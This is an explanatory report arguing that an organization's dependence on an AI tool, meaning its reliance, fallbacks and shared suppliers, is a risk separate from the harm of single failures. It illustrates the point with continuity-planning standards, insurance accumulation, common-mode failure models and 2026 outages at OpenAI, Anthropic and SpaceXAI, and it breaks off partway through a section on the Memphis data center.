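# Organizational dependence on AI as a risk separate from the harm of single incidents

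## What does it mean for an organization to depend on an AI tool?

An organization's dependence on an AI tool is how much, and for how long, its work suffers when the tool becomes unavailable or goes wrong. This differs from the more familiar idea of harm per incident. A program that summarizes documents may do very little damage when it gets one summary wrong, but the office using it may be in serious trouble when the program stops running.

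### The layers of an AI service

An office usually buys an AI application from a software firm rather than building its own. When a clerk asks the application to summarize a forty-page lease, the application adds instructions the clerk never sees and sends everything over the internet to a model, the trained system that writes the summary. The model runs on specialized chips in a data center, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computing power. The summary comes back through the application a few seconds later. The clerk sees one product, but four companies may help provide it, and the office may have a contract with only one of them.

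The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, foundation models and user-facing applications. A foundation model is a large model that one firm trains at great expense and many others build on. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, calls a supplier's supplier an "nth party". For example, a bank that has never bought an AI chip still depends indirectly on the chip maker through its cloud provider. A few firms dominate several of these layers, and some now operate in more than one. An organization with the right staff can avoid part of the chain by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own machines.

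Each layer can fail separately. The software firm may go bankrupt, the model company may retire the version that the application uses, or the data center may lose power. These failures all look the same to the clerk, because no summary arrives. A change to the model that makes its summaries slightly worse is harder to notice, since the tool keeps running.

### One assistant in three offices

Suppose that three offices buy the same document-summarizing assistant.

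An organization can use an AI tool often without depending on it. Suppose solicitors at a small law firm open AI summaries of contracts dozens of times a day to get their bearings, but still read every contract from start to finish. If the tool became unavailable, they would be annoyed but would carry on working.

A town planning department uses an AI assistant to sort letters of objection. The planners stopped reading every letter last year, but they remember how to sort them by hand and still have the old checklist. Without the assistant, they would fall behind, borrow two people from another team and return to a normal pace in about a week.

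An insurer used to employ twelve people to read medical reports for its claims handlers. It bought an AI assistant to do this work and dismissed all twelve. The handlers have no time to read the reports themselves, and few know what to look for. If the assistant becomes unavailable, most claims wait until it is restored, or until the insurer finds another product or hires and trains new readers.

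An organization's dependence on an AI tool rises with its reliance, meaning the share and importance of its work that passes through the tool. A better fallback, meaning a tested way to keep working without the tool, lowers dependence. The assistant performs equally well and makes the same mistakes in all three places, but they differ in reliance and fallback. The law firm uses the assistant heavily but relies on it very little, because none of its work has to wait for a summary. The planners rely on it and their fallback is weak from lack of practice, while the insurer has no fallback.

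If the vendor shut down for good, some offices would lose far more work than others, as these invented numbers illustrate. The loss in days of output is the share of output lost multiplied by the number of working days until the office recovers. If the law firm works 2% more slowly for five days, it loses a tenth of a day's output. A planning department that loses 30% of its output for five days loses a day and a half. An insurer that loses 90% of its claims work for the sixty days it takes to hire and train readers loses fifty-four days of that work.

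That sum does not depend on how many other offices bought the assistant. Ubiquity, meaning how many organizations use the same tool, model or supplier, is a property of a sector. If one insurer loses its assistant, only that insurer's customers wait, but if most insurers lose it on the same morning, nearly every claimant waits. Ubiquity can also weaken a fallback that seemed adequate. An insurer that plans to hire temporary readers from an agency may find none available if nine competitors have already called the same agency.

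### Severity, criticality and the rest

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "risk" in its ordinary technical sense, as an estimate that combines the probability of a bad event with the extent of its impact. Severity, or per-incident harm, is the damage done by one failure of a tool in one place, such as a single claim that the insurer wrongly pays because a summary left something out. An assistant can have low severity in all three offices and still leave the insurer in the position just described.

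Criticality is the importance of the service that the tool supports, to the organization or to the public. Emergency dispatch is more critical than an office newsletter. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply another tool or vendor can take over. A tool can support critical work and still be easy to replace. For example, a dispatch center that uses AI to transcribe calls may lose little when the transcription stops, because the dispatchers can type. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations, and adds that an easily replaced service may be less critical. This rule is sensible for a bank supervisor, but it combines the importance of the work and the ease of replacing the tool in one judgment, and an organization can change the second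 far more easily than the first.

Replacing an AI tool usually takes work. The insurer would have to connect a new product to its claims database, rewrite instructions that its staff had tuned to the old model, and check the new summaries before trusting them. It would also need to find out which model the new product uses, because a product that runs on the same model is no substitute if the model is what failed.

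Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one organization impairs a whole sector or system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea to banking, where one much-cited definition contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its individual parts. The paper lists the failure of a single, widely adopted model as one way AI could create systemic risk. European laws on online platforms and on AI each use the term in their own way.

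### Rating the loss of a system, and timing it

Computer security specialists have rated loss of access to a system separately from other kinds of damage for more than twenty years. Under the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), US federal agencies rate three possible losses for each system they run, each as low, moderate or high. Loss of confidentiality means someone sees information they should not. Loss of integrity means someone improperly alters or destroys information. Loss of availability means the people who need the system cannot get to it.

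Confidentiality and availability ratings often differ. One of NIST's examples is a power plant that supplies a large military installation. Disclosing the plant's live sensor readings would do no harm, so confidentiality is rated "not applicable", but losing access to them would have a high impact. Sensitive contract information at a purchasing office, by contrast, is rated moderate for confidentiality and low for availability.

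NIST defines its low, moderate and high levels partly by the "extent and duration" of the damage to an organization's work, which is very close to the definition of dependence. The organization can still perform its primary functions at the low and moderate levels, but noticeably less well at low and significantly less well at moderate. At the high level, it cannot perform one or more of them. For the same software, the law firm would be rated low, the planning department moderate and the insurer high.

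FIPS 199 fits AI imperfectly. It defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorized modification or destruction of information, so a model's ordinary errors, such as misreading a medical report, don't fit well under integrity. NIST also tells agencies to consider the overall national interest, but the standard's impact scale does not account for how many other organizations lose the same supplier at the same time.

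Continuity planners, who keep an organization working through disruptions, turn the availability rating into hours and days. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines the maximum tolerable downtime as the longest total outage that those responsible for a process will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay down before the effects on other systems and on the work become unacceptable. This objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, to leave time to clear the work that piles up during the outage. If the planning department can tolerate five days without sorted letters and needs two days to clear the backlog, it must have a working system or substitute by the end of the third day.

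In a NIST example with made-up times, an agency has 72 hours to resume processing invoices but only 30 to resume preparing reports. The invoice outage affects more than 1,000 staff, while the late report brings bad press. The number of people a stoppage affects therefore does not determine how urgent it is.

How much an organization spends on fallback depends on these targets. Under the rules the guide describes, a system with a low availability rating needs no alternate site for processing or storage, while for a high rating NIST suggests mirrored systems and a standby site. The guide's sample policy also requires agencies to test their recovery plans, and the staff who carry them out, every year, so a checklist that nobody has tried since the assistant was introduced would not meet it.

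An AI service's customer usually cannot restart it after an outage. The insurer may set a recovery time objective of eight hours, but if the model belongs to another company, the insurer controls only how long it takes to switch vendors or go back to paper.

British financial regulators use a related measure called the impact tolerance, which is the most disruption an important business service can undergo before the harm to customers or the financial system becomes intolerable. Firms usually state it as a length of time. Unlike the recovery time objective, which is set for a computer system inside the firm, it is based on the needs of people outside the firm who rely on the service.

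Measuring tolerable downtime in hours also shows why frequency of use is a poor guide to dependence. The law firm uses its assistant dozens of times a day but could stop using it in the middle of the day. A finance team might use an AI tool only once a month, to reconcile the accounts for a legally required filing. Early in the month, the team could do without the tool for weeks. The day before the deadline, the team can tolerate only a few hours of downtime, and if nobody remembers how to do the reconciliation by hand, the tool is indispensable.

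### What adoption figures leave out

Most available statistics count users. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 British businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. In the United States, Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 24.6% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the same survey and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of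 those with one to four.

Such numbers vary a good deal with what is measured. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Weighting firms by number of employees raises that 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. Counting payments gives a still higher figure, with more than half of all businesses paying for an AI product or service as of September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

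*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 41% of individuals in one survey used generative AI for work, compared with 18% of firms. Part of that gap may come from large employers, and part from staff who use tools that their managers never bought and would not think to include in a continuity plan. Weekly or monthly user totals for ChatGPT and Gemini are an even less reliable guide to organizational use, because they count people rather than organizations and include those who use the services at home.

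None of these figures measures how much a business relies on AI or whether it has a fallback. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for and a business that has only automated its customer service both "use" AI, though not in the same way. The difference may be large. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Somebody was actively using AI at 69% of the firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

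Offices like the insurer's seem to have been rare last winter. In the Census Bureau survey responses that Tabarrok quotes, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months and 95.7% reported no change. This is decent evidence against mass dismissals, but weaker evidence that firms still have people to fall back on, because a firm can also lose its readers by not replacing those who leave, or can start up without any.

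Finance is one of the few sectors where anyone has asked how much the tools matter. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarized by the Financial Stability Board, British financial firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, and about 12% of their uses of foundation models. These ratings are the firms' own judgments, and they are two years old in a fast-moving field. The Board warns that criticality varies from firm to firm and changes as reliance grows, so it wants firms to reassess it periodically. The planning department, for instance, could become as dependent as the insurer without buying anything new if the planners who remember the checklist retire.

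## Why can a tool with little harm per incident still be a large risk?

Most risk scores combine the probability of a single failure with the damage it would do. Hacker and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines risk this way. Suppose an AI assistant omits something important from one summary in a thousand, and each omission costs $200 on average. The expected cost is twenty cents per summary, so the assistant looks nearly harmless.

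Engineers often use a more detailed method called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a product can fail and score each one from 1 to 10 on how bad the effect would be, how often the failure is likely to happen, and how hard it would be to catch in time. They then multiply the three scores, for a maximum of 1,000, and work on the failures with the highest results first.

Suppose the insurer that dismissed its twelve readers scores the ways its assistant could fail. An omission in a summary might get 3 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, because nobody rereads the reports. Multiplied together, these scores give 120. A long outage might get 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence, but only 1 for detection, because the whole office would notice at once. Its total is 18, so it ranks near the bottom of the list, even though noticing the outage doesn't restore the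 assistant.

Many teams guard against this by reviewing every failure with a very high severity score, regardless of the product of its scores. But the method has no separate score for how long a failure lasts, what people can do in the meantime, or how many other organizations fail at the same time. The first two count only if somebody thinks to include them in the severity score.

### Ten thousand firms

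Suppose that 10,000 firms use AI tools, and each has a 1% chance every year of a failure that costs it $100,000.

If the failures are independent, about 100 firms fail in an average year and lose $10 million in total. The loss varies little, staying between $8 million and $12 million (80 to 120 failures) in about 19 years out of 20. The chance that all 10,000 firms fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

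Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, and the only thing that can go wrong is a fault in that model. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail. Nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year every firm fails, and together they lose $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the loss in the worst year is a hundred times that.

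A firm cannot tell these two situations apart by looking at its own risk, which is 1% in both. Past incidents may not help either. Over ten years, independent failures would produce about 1,000 cases to study. The shared fault has about a 90% chance of producing none in that time, which would make the sector look safe.

Real sectors fall somewhere in between. If nine-tenths of each firm's risk comes from its own mistakes and one-tenth from the shared model, about 90 firms fail in an ordinary year. The small shared risk also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that every firm in the sector fails, which would be a billion-dollar loss.

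The shared component is probably larger for AI tools than for the staff they replace. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) look at how to insure AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. They point out that employees can also be tricked, but nobody updates all employees' minds at the same time. They also give two reasons to think one model company's failure would not stop everyone: model companies run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with a different model company. The report gives no figures for how many developers have such backups or how well the backups work.

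### Longer failures

The example uses a fixed loss of $100,000 per firm, but the actual loss depends on how long the failure lasts. Because unfinished work piles up, a failure that lasts twice as long can cause more than twice the loss.

Suppose the insurer receives 100 claims a day and can process 110 with its assistant. If the assistant is down for one day and the insurer processes no claims, 100 claims are left over. The insurer can clear only ten extra claims a day, so it needs ten days to catch up. If a claim-day is one claim waiting one day, the outage causes 550 claim-days of delay. A five-day outage leaves 500 claims, which take fifty days to clear, and causes 13,750 claim-days of delay. An outage five times as long therefore causes twenty-five times as much delay.

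In general, if *a* claims arrive each day, the insurer can process *c* per day, and the outage lasts *T* days, the total delay is *acT*² / [2(*c* − *a*)]. The delay grows with the square of the outage's length. It also rises sharply as the insurer's spare capacity, *c* − *a*, approaches zero.

A manual fallback reduces the total delay by a larger percentage than the share of claims it handles. If the insurer has enough trained staff to process 60 claims a day by hand, a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 200 claims, which takes twenty days to clear. The total delay is 2,500 claim-days, less than a fifth of what it would be without those staff.

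These numbers are invented, and cost may not rise in proportion to delay. It might rise more slowly if staff improvise or customers don't mind waiting, and it might jump when a firm misses a legal deadline or runs out of cash. Competition for temporary staff would probably slow recovery in a shared failure, so the billion-dollar estimate may be too low.

### The argument for a separate dimension

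The case for treating dependence as a separate dimension of risk rests on four premises:

1. A severity score describes what one failure does in one place.
2. Two organizations can lose very different amounts when the same tool fails, as the law firm and the insurer would. They may differ in their fallbacks, in how long they need to recover and in how many others fail with them.
3. These differences come from staffing, contracts and the market. Somebody could test the insurer's assistant on a million medical reports without learning that the insurer had dismissed its readers.
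4. A better tool does not reliably reduce these differences, and may increase them.

If all four are true, a buyer or regulator who looks only at severity and frequency will miss a risk that they must measure and manage differently.

The claim about better tools is the least certain. The insurer probably would not have dismissed its readers if the assistant had been wrong half the time, so accuracy made the dependence possible. But an accurate tool might also save enough money to pay for a second vendor. The outcome depends on how managers use the savings.

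### Trustworthy systems and services that survive

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) makes a similar argument about British financial firms. Shelby separates two questions that firms tend to treat as one. The first is whether an AI system is fit to rely on, meaning that it is accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised. The second is whether the service survives when the system fails.

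In one of Shelby's examples, a firm that checks payments for suspicious activity switches from a fixed set of rules to a machine-learning model and scraps the rules. The model may pass every test of accuracy and fairness, but the firm now has no other way to check payments. Another firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and keeps a call center that could take over. This firm can manage without the assistant, as long as it doesn't cut the call center's staff because few customers are calling.

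Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has shut down the old manual process or let it decay. Many firms cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. In Shelby's view, it protects them only if they keep enough people who can do the work without the AI and have those people practice.

Shelby also suggests that firms overlook the problem because the teams that check models for accuracy and fairness are usually separate from the teams that keep services running, and the two rarely share records. The paper has no survey to show how common this is, and its cases are invented. It makes a good case that trustworthiness and resilience are different properties, but its stronger claim, that the material risk of AI adoption now lies in the gap between them, would need evidence about actual losses.

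The distinction is less clear when a tool keeps running but gets worse. Shelby describes a lender whose credit-scoring model was built for one group of customers. When the lender moves into a new market, the model still scores every application on time, but its scores become less and less accurate. The lender's outage reports would not show this problem. Someone has to notice that the scores are wrong, and the people best placed to do so are often the ones who could do the work by hand.

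### Severity without dependence, and the reverse

If severity and dependence are separate, each should sometimes occur without the other. Trout and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that Google's AI search feature invented false claims about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, and that these claims cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If that is right, the errors did severe harm, but dependence did not contribute to it. Wolf River did not need the feature for its work, and people searching for a solar company could have used ordinary search results.

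Shelby imagines a firm that uses one outside model for its customer-service assistant, for several internal tools and to analyze new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, and a mistake in any of them might do little harm. But if the model's provider fails, the firm loses all of them at once.

Severity and dependence often go together, though. When the work is vital, such as checking payments for fraud, a wrong answer and a long outage are both serious. A severity score is therefore a partial guide to dependence, and it is least useful for routine office tools that nobody thinks of as dangerous.

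### Is dependence just severity, added up correctly?

A skeptic could accept everything so far and still see no need to treat dependence as a separate dimension of risk. An outage is also an incident, so someone can estimate its probability and measure its severity as the total damage to every firm for as long as it lasts. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion can then go in a risk table like any other incident. On this view, the mistake in the example of the 10,000 firms is counting the damage at only one of them.

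The objection is correct as accounting. Every loss from dependence is eventually a harm to somebody, so a complete list of possible failures, with the right probabilities, would include all of these losses. The objection is also useful as a warning, because a regulator who scores the severity of a sector-wide outage and then adds points for dependence may be counting the same loss twice.

Hacker and colleagues argue that in some systemic failures an institution stops working, and the damage exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. This kind of harm seems not to fit this accounting, but the skeptic can add the loss of the institution to the list of harms.

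Separating severity from dependence is useful in practice because they have different causes and need different measurements and remedies. The model produces the bad summaries, but losing it would halt work for sixty days because the insurer dismissed the staff who used to read the reports. To estimate the harm from errors, the insurer can test the assistant on a sample of reports and work out what the mistakes would cost. To measure its dependence, it could switch the assistant off for a day and see how much work gets done. It would also need to know how many competitors use the same model, which it probably cannot find out alone.

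Switching to a more accurate model reduces errors but does not help during an outage. Adding a second vendor does, though its model may make just as many errors. The two aims can conflict. If every insurer switches to the most accurate model, each makes fewer mistakes, but all of them then depend on one supplier. A single measure of total risk would not show whether errors or dependence had grown, which is a reason to measure and limit them separately.

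### Is dependence just a sign of a useful tool?

Organizations come to depend on things that work. Most offices would struggle without electricity, email or spreadsheets, and a tool nobody would miss is probably not worth buying. A score that counts dependence against a tool may therefore penalize the best tools.

Dependence can be a good bargain for a single firm. Suppose the insurer saves $720,000 a year by dismissing twelve readers who earn $60,000 each. If it has a 1% chance each year of losing the assistant, and the loss would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year.

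Organizations benefit from a tool by relying on it, which is a good reason not to treat dependence as a fault but a weaker reason not to measure it. Dependence also varies with what an organization can fall back on if the tool fails, and the organization can often improve that fallback without using the tool any less. Hospitals, for example, depend heavily on electricity, and they install generators rather than use less of it.

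Keeping two of the twelve readers as a fallback would cost the insurer $120,000 a year, more than its expected loss, so it might reasonably decide not to. But that calculation includes only the insurer's own money. A regulator would have reason to also consider the claimants who would wait months for payment and the competitors who would be trying to hire the same readers in a shared failure.

### How insurers handle many claims from one cause

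Insurers treat the size of one claim separately from accumulation, which means many claims from one cause. An insurer collects premiums from many customers to pay the few who have losses. This works well if the losses are mostly independent.

Suppose one insurer covers all 10,000 firms in the earlier example. Each firm's expected loss is $1,000 a year. If failures are independent, $15 million is enough to pay every claim in virtually any year. If they share one cause, the insurer needs about $1 billion. Trout and colleagues describe more generally how insurers have to hold much more capital when losses vary more, even if the expected loss stays the same.

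If investors want 5% a year for tying up that $1 billion in capital, the cost is $50 million a year, or $5,000 per firm. That would raise the premium from a little over $1,000 to about $6,000, and few firms would pay that to cover an expected loss of $1,000. The real price would probably be lower, because a large insurer can use the same capital to back other risks, such as hurricanes.

Insurance contracts also treat the two problems differently. A per-claim limit caps what the insurer pays for one claim, while an aggregation clause sets out when several claims count as one. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues ask a similar question about AI, which is whether it counts as one loss or many when a bad dataset leads a model to make similar errors for many customers.

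Losses can accumulate across companies that don't depend on the tool involved. A single court ruling, for example, can make thousands of companies liable for something they all do. But in AI, dependence on a shared supplier is one of the main sources of accumulation. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges AI risks against six conditions that make a risk insurable. Hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact, meets all six. The failure of a foundation model that many policyholders share fails three, because the losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and the premium would be more than customers would pay.

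The paper relays a similar view from Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker. He argues that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but cannot easily price a model supplier's mistake that hits many companies at once. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can identify the storm and measure its strength, while a model that gradually gets worse has no obvious starting point and no similar scale for measuring the problem.

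### Insurers' response in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wording that many US insurers use. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers filed.

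Insurers do not necessarily use the approved forms. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study by RAND, a US research institute, which found that most insurers neither exclude AI losses nor explicitly cover them. This leaves customers to argue over wording that was not written with AI in mind. The study has no data on how many insurers adopted the standard exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

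Meanwhile, other companies began to sell AI insurance. Armilla launched a policy in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) followed that summer. Some policies now pay up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues compared the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. Eight of the products advertised cover for hallucinations, but none covered the combined losses of many policyholders when a shared model fails. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently control their exposure to such combined losses by keeping coverage limits low and excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models.

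The broad exclusions are weak evidence that insurers fear shared failures in particular, because they also cover large single claims. Insurers had other reasons to be nervous, including a rapid rise in AI lawsuits. The exclusions for failures at model companies are better evidence, because they specifically target losses that would lead to many claims at once.

Neither kind of exclusion shows how large those losses would be, and some of the warnings come from people with a stake in the answer. Trout works for AIUC. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some people in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated. Kalinich co-wrote that report, as did Sasha Romanosky, who also co-wrote the RAND study.

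Claims records cannot yet settle the question, because no detailed loss data has been published for any of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined. They say a serious failure at a model company would count against their view if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

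## How can one vendor's failure stop many organizations at once?

Suppose ten insurers buy claims assistants from five software firms, two insurers to each firm. If one software firm goes bankrupt, two insurers lose their assistant. But if four of the five products run on the same model, a fault in that model stops eight insurers. If the fifth product's model runs in the same company's data centers as the shared model, a failure there could stop all ten. None of the insurers chose to share a supplier, and most would have no way of knowing that they do.

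Vendor concentration means that a few firms supply a service to many customers. In this example, concentration is low among the software firms that the insurers buy from and much higher further down the supply chain.

### Who supplies each layer

Specialized chips are the most concentrated layer, according to the Financial Stability Board, which lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC among the key players. Nvidia and AMD rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make the advanced chips they design, so the four companies are not independent alternatives. If TSMC's factories stopped, AI assistants would keep running on chips already in data centers, but a shortage would develop over the following months.

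When an AI vendor runs short of computing power, its customers face limits on how much they can use. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was struggling to meet demand from developers and imposed strict usage caps, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some subscribers had even lower limits at peak hours. An office that relied on the tool all day could reach its limit by mid-morning, even without an outage.

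Failures in computing infrastructure can reach customers within minutes. A few global companies dominate this layer, partly because it is expensive for competitors to enter and for customers to leave. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms in a 2024 survey to name their top three cloud suppliers, three companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

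The supply of models was less concentrated, but its concentration was also rising. The top three model companies made up 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. This seems to be a count of mentions, so a bank that uses a model to summarize ten emails a week may count as much as one that uses it to check every payment. Over the same two years, the share of AI uses implemented by outside companies rose from 17% to 33%.

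Companies that already have many users have an advantage in training data, because users generate data, which improves the service and attracts more users. A finished model would keep working if its developer lost a data supplier, but a flaw in a widely used dataset could give several companies' models the same blind spot. Application markets vary most in concentration. The Board suggests that a few platforms might control the market for AI customer-management tools in finance, while other markets have many sellers.

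The British figures cover one industry in one country, and they measure how often firms use the same suppliers but not how quickly a firm could switch. When the Board surveyed financial authorities in 2025, it found little evidence that they were examining this in any depth.

### One company in several layers

A vertically integrated company owns several layers of the chain. Google, for instance, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its office software. The Financial Stability Board notes that such companies bundle their services and some set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other companies' technology.

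Integration can make a service more reliable. If a summary needs four separate companies to be working, and each is independently up 99.9% of the time, the summary is available only 99.6% of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine for any one of the companies. A single owner may also be better at managing the connections between layers.

If something goes badly wrong at one company, a customer that gets its model, file storage and email from it may lose all three together, including the email it would need to organize a return to paper. Leaving that company is also harder, because the customer has to replace several services at once.

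### Suppliers that customers never see

On July 23, 2026, some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT assistant and Codex coding tool got errors for much of the day, as did businesses whose own software connects to OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an unnamed infrastructure provider.

At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, the provider's system for routine network maintenance went beyond its intended equipment and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began steering traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and the provider undid the change before noon. Then the provider's automatic defenses against floods of malicious traffic switched on in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. The services did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m.

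A law firm whose contract software used an OpenAI model would have seen only an error in that software. The firm would have had no agreement with the company at fault and no way to look up its maintenance record. The Financial Stability Board considers these indirect suppliers one of the hardest parts of the AI supply chain to assess. It suggests that authorities combine information from many institutions, because a regulator with supplier lists from a hundred banks can spot a supplier they have in common, which no single bank would recognize from its own list.

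Buying two products from one vendor gives little protection against this kind of failure. Two days later, OpenAI made a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service used for logins and other functions, and ChatGPT, Codex and the API all had errors. A firm that kept ChatGPT as its fallback for a product built on OpenAI's models would have found both unreliable that night.

### What a second vendor is worth

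The obvious protection is a second vendor. Its value depends on how often both vendors are down at the same time. Nuclear engineers have had a simple way to estimate the rate of simultaneous failures since the 1970s.

A nuclear plant keeps several emergency generators so that it can cool the reactor if it loses power from the grid. If each generator fails to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, two will fail together one time in ten thousand. The actual rate can be higher because a flood, a bad batch of fuel or a mistake that the same mechanic makes twice can disable both. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

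The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for such common-mode failures in 1975. The model divides each machine's failures into two parts. A fraction, β, comes from causes that disable every machine at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one machine at a time. If each machine is out of action for a fraction *Q* of the time, the fraction of time that two machines are both out is approximately

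β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

The first term is the shared failures, and the second is coincidence.

Suppose two AI vendors are each down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime comes from failures they share, those failures last 8.8 hours, and separate failures that happen to overlap add about 43 minutes. Both vendors are then down at once for about 9.5 hours a year, nearly eleven times as long as if their failures were independent.

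Adding a third vendor barely helps when the vendors share some of their downtime. If their failures were independent, a third would cut the time when every vendor is down from 53 minutes to 32 seconds. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime is shared, it cuts that time only from 9.5 hours to 8.8, and adding more vendors cannot bring it meaningfully lower. Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a twentieth would bring two vendors' joint downtime to about 5.2 hours. A customer with two vendors should therefore find out what they have in common before paying for a third.

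The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects every vendor, while a real one might affect only two out of three. Engineers have developed more detailed versions that allow for such partial failures. A tenth is a common starting value for safety equipment when data are scarce, but there seems to be no published estimate for AI vendors.

The figure of 1% is a little high for the largest services. OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. That is about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and thirteen for Claude. If their outages were independent, they would be expected to overlap for less than three minutes in those 90 days. On the morning of September 3, 2026, both were failing for more than half an hour.

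### September 3, 2026

That Thursday, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (owned by SpaceXAI, which some news reports still call xAI) all had problems within an hour and a half of one another. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

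| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., followed by a second period of errors | A routing error |

All three therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Some users could still reach Claude and ChatGPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI described higher error rates. SpaceXAI's status page listed Grok's problem as a "models outage", which suggests a more complete failure.

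Reports disagree about some of the times. ITPro reports that OpenAI closed its incident at 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55. Engadget says users began reporting problems with ChatGPT at about 7:30, which is before OpenAI says the routing error began. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but gives an earlier start for Claude, and adds that some Claude models took longer than others to recover. Some of these discrepancies probably arise because errors, user complaints and official notices start at different times. The seven-minute gap between Claude and Grok is too small to show which failed first.

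Users complained about Google's Gemini as well, but Google confirmed no outage.

#### The Memphis connection

SpaceXAI apologized to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Musk said the company was taking steps to prevent a repeat, but neither he nor the company explained what had failed.

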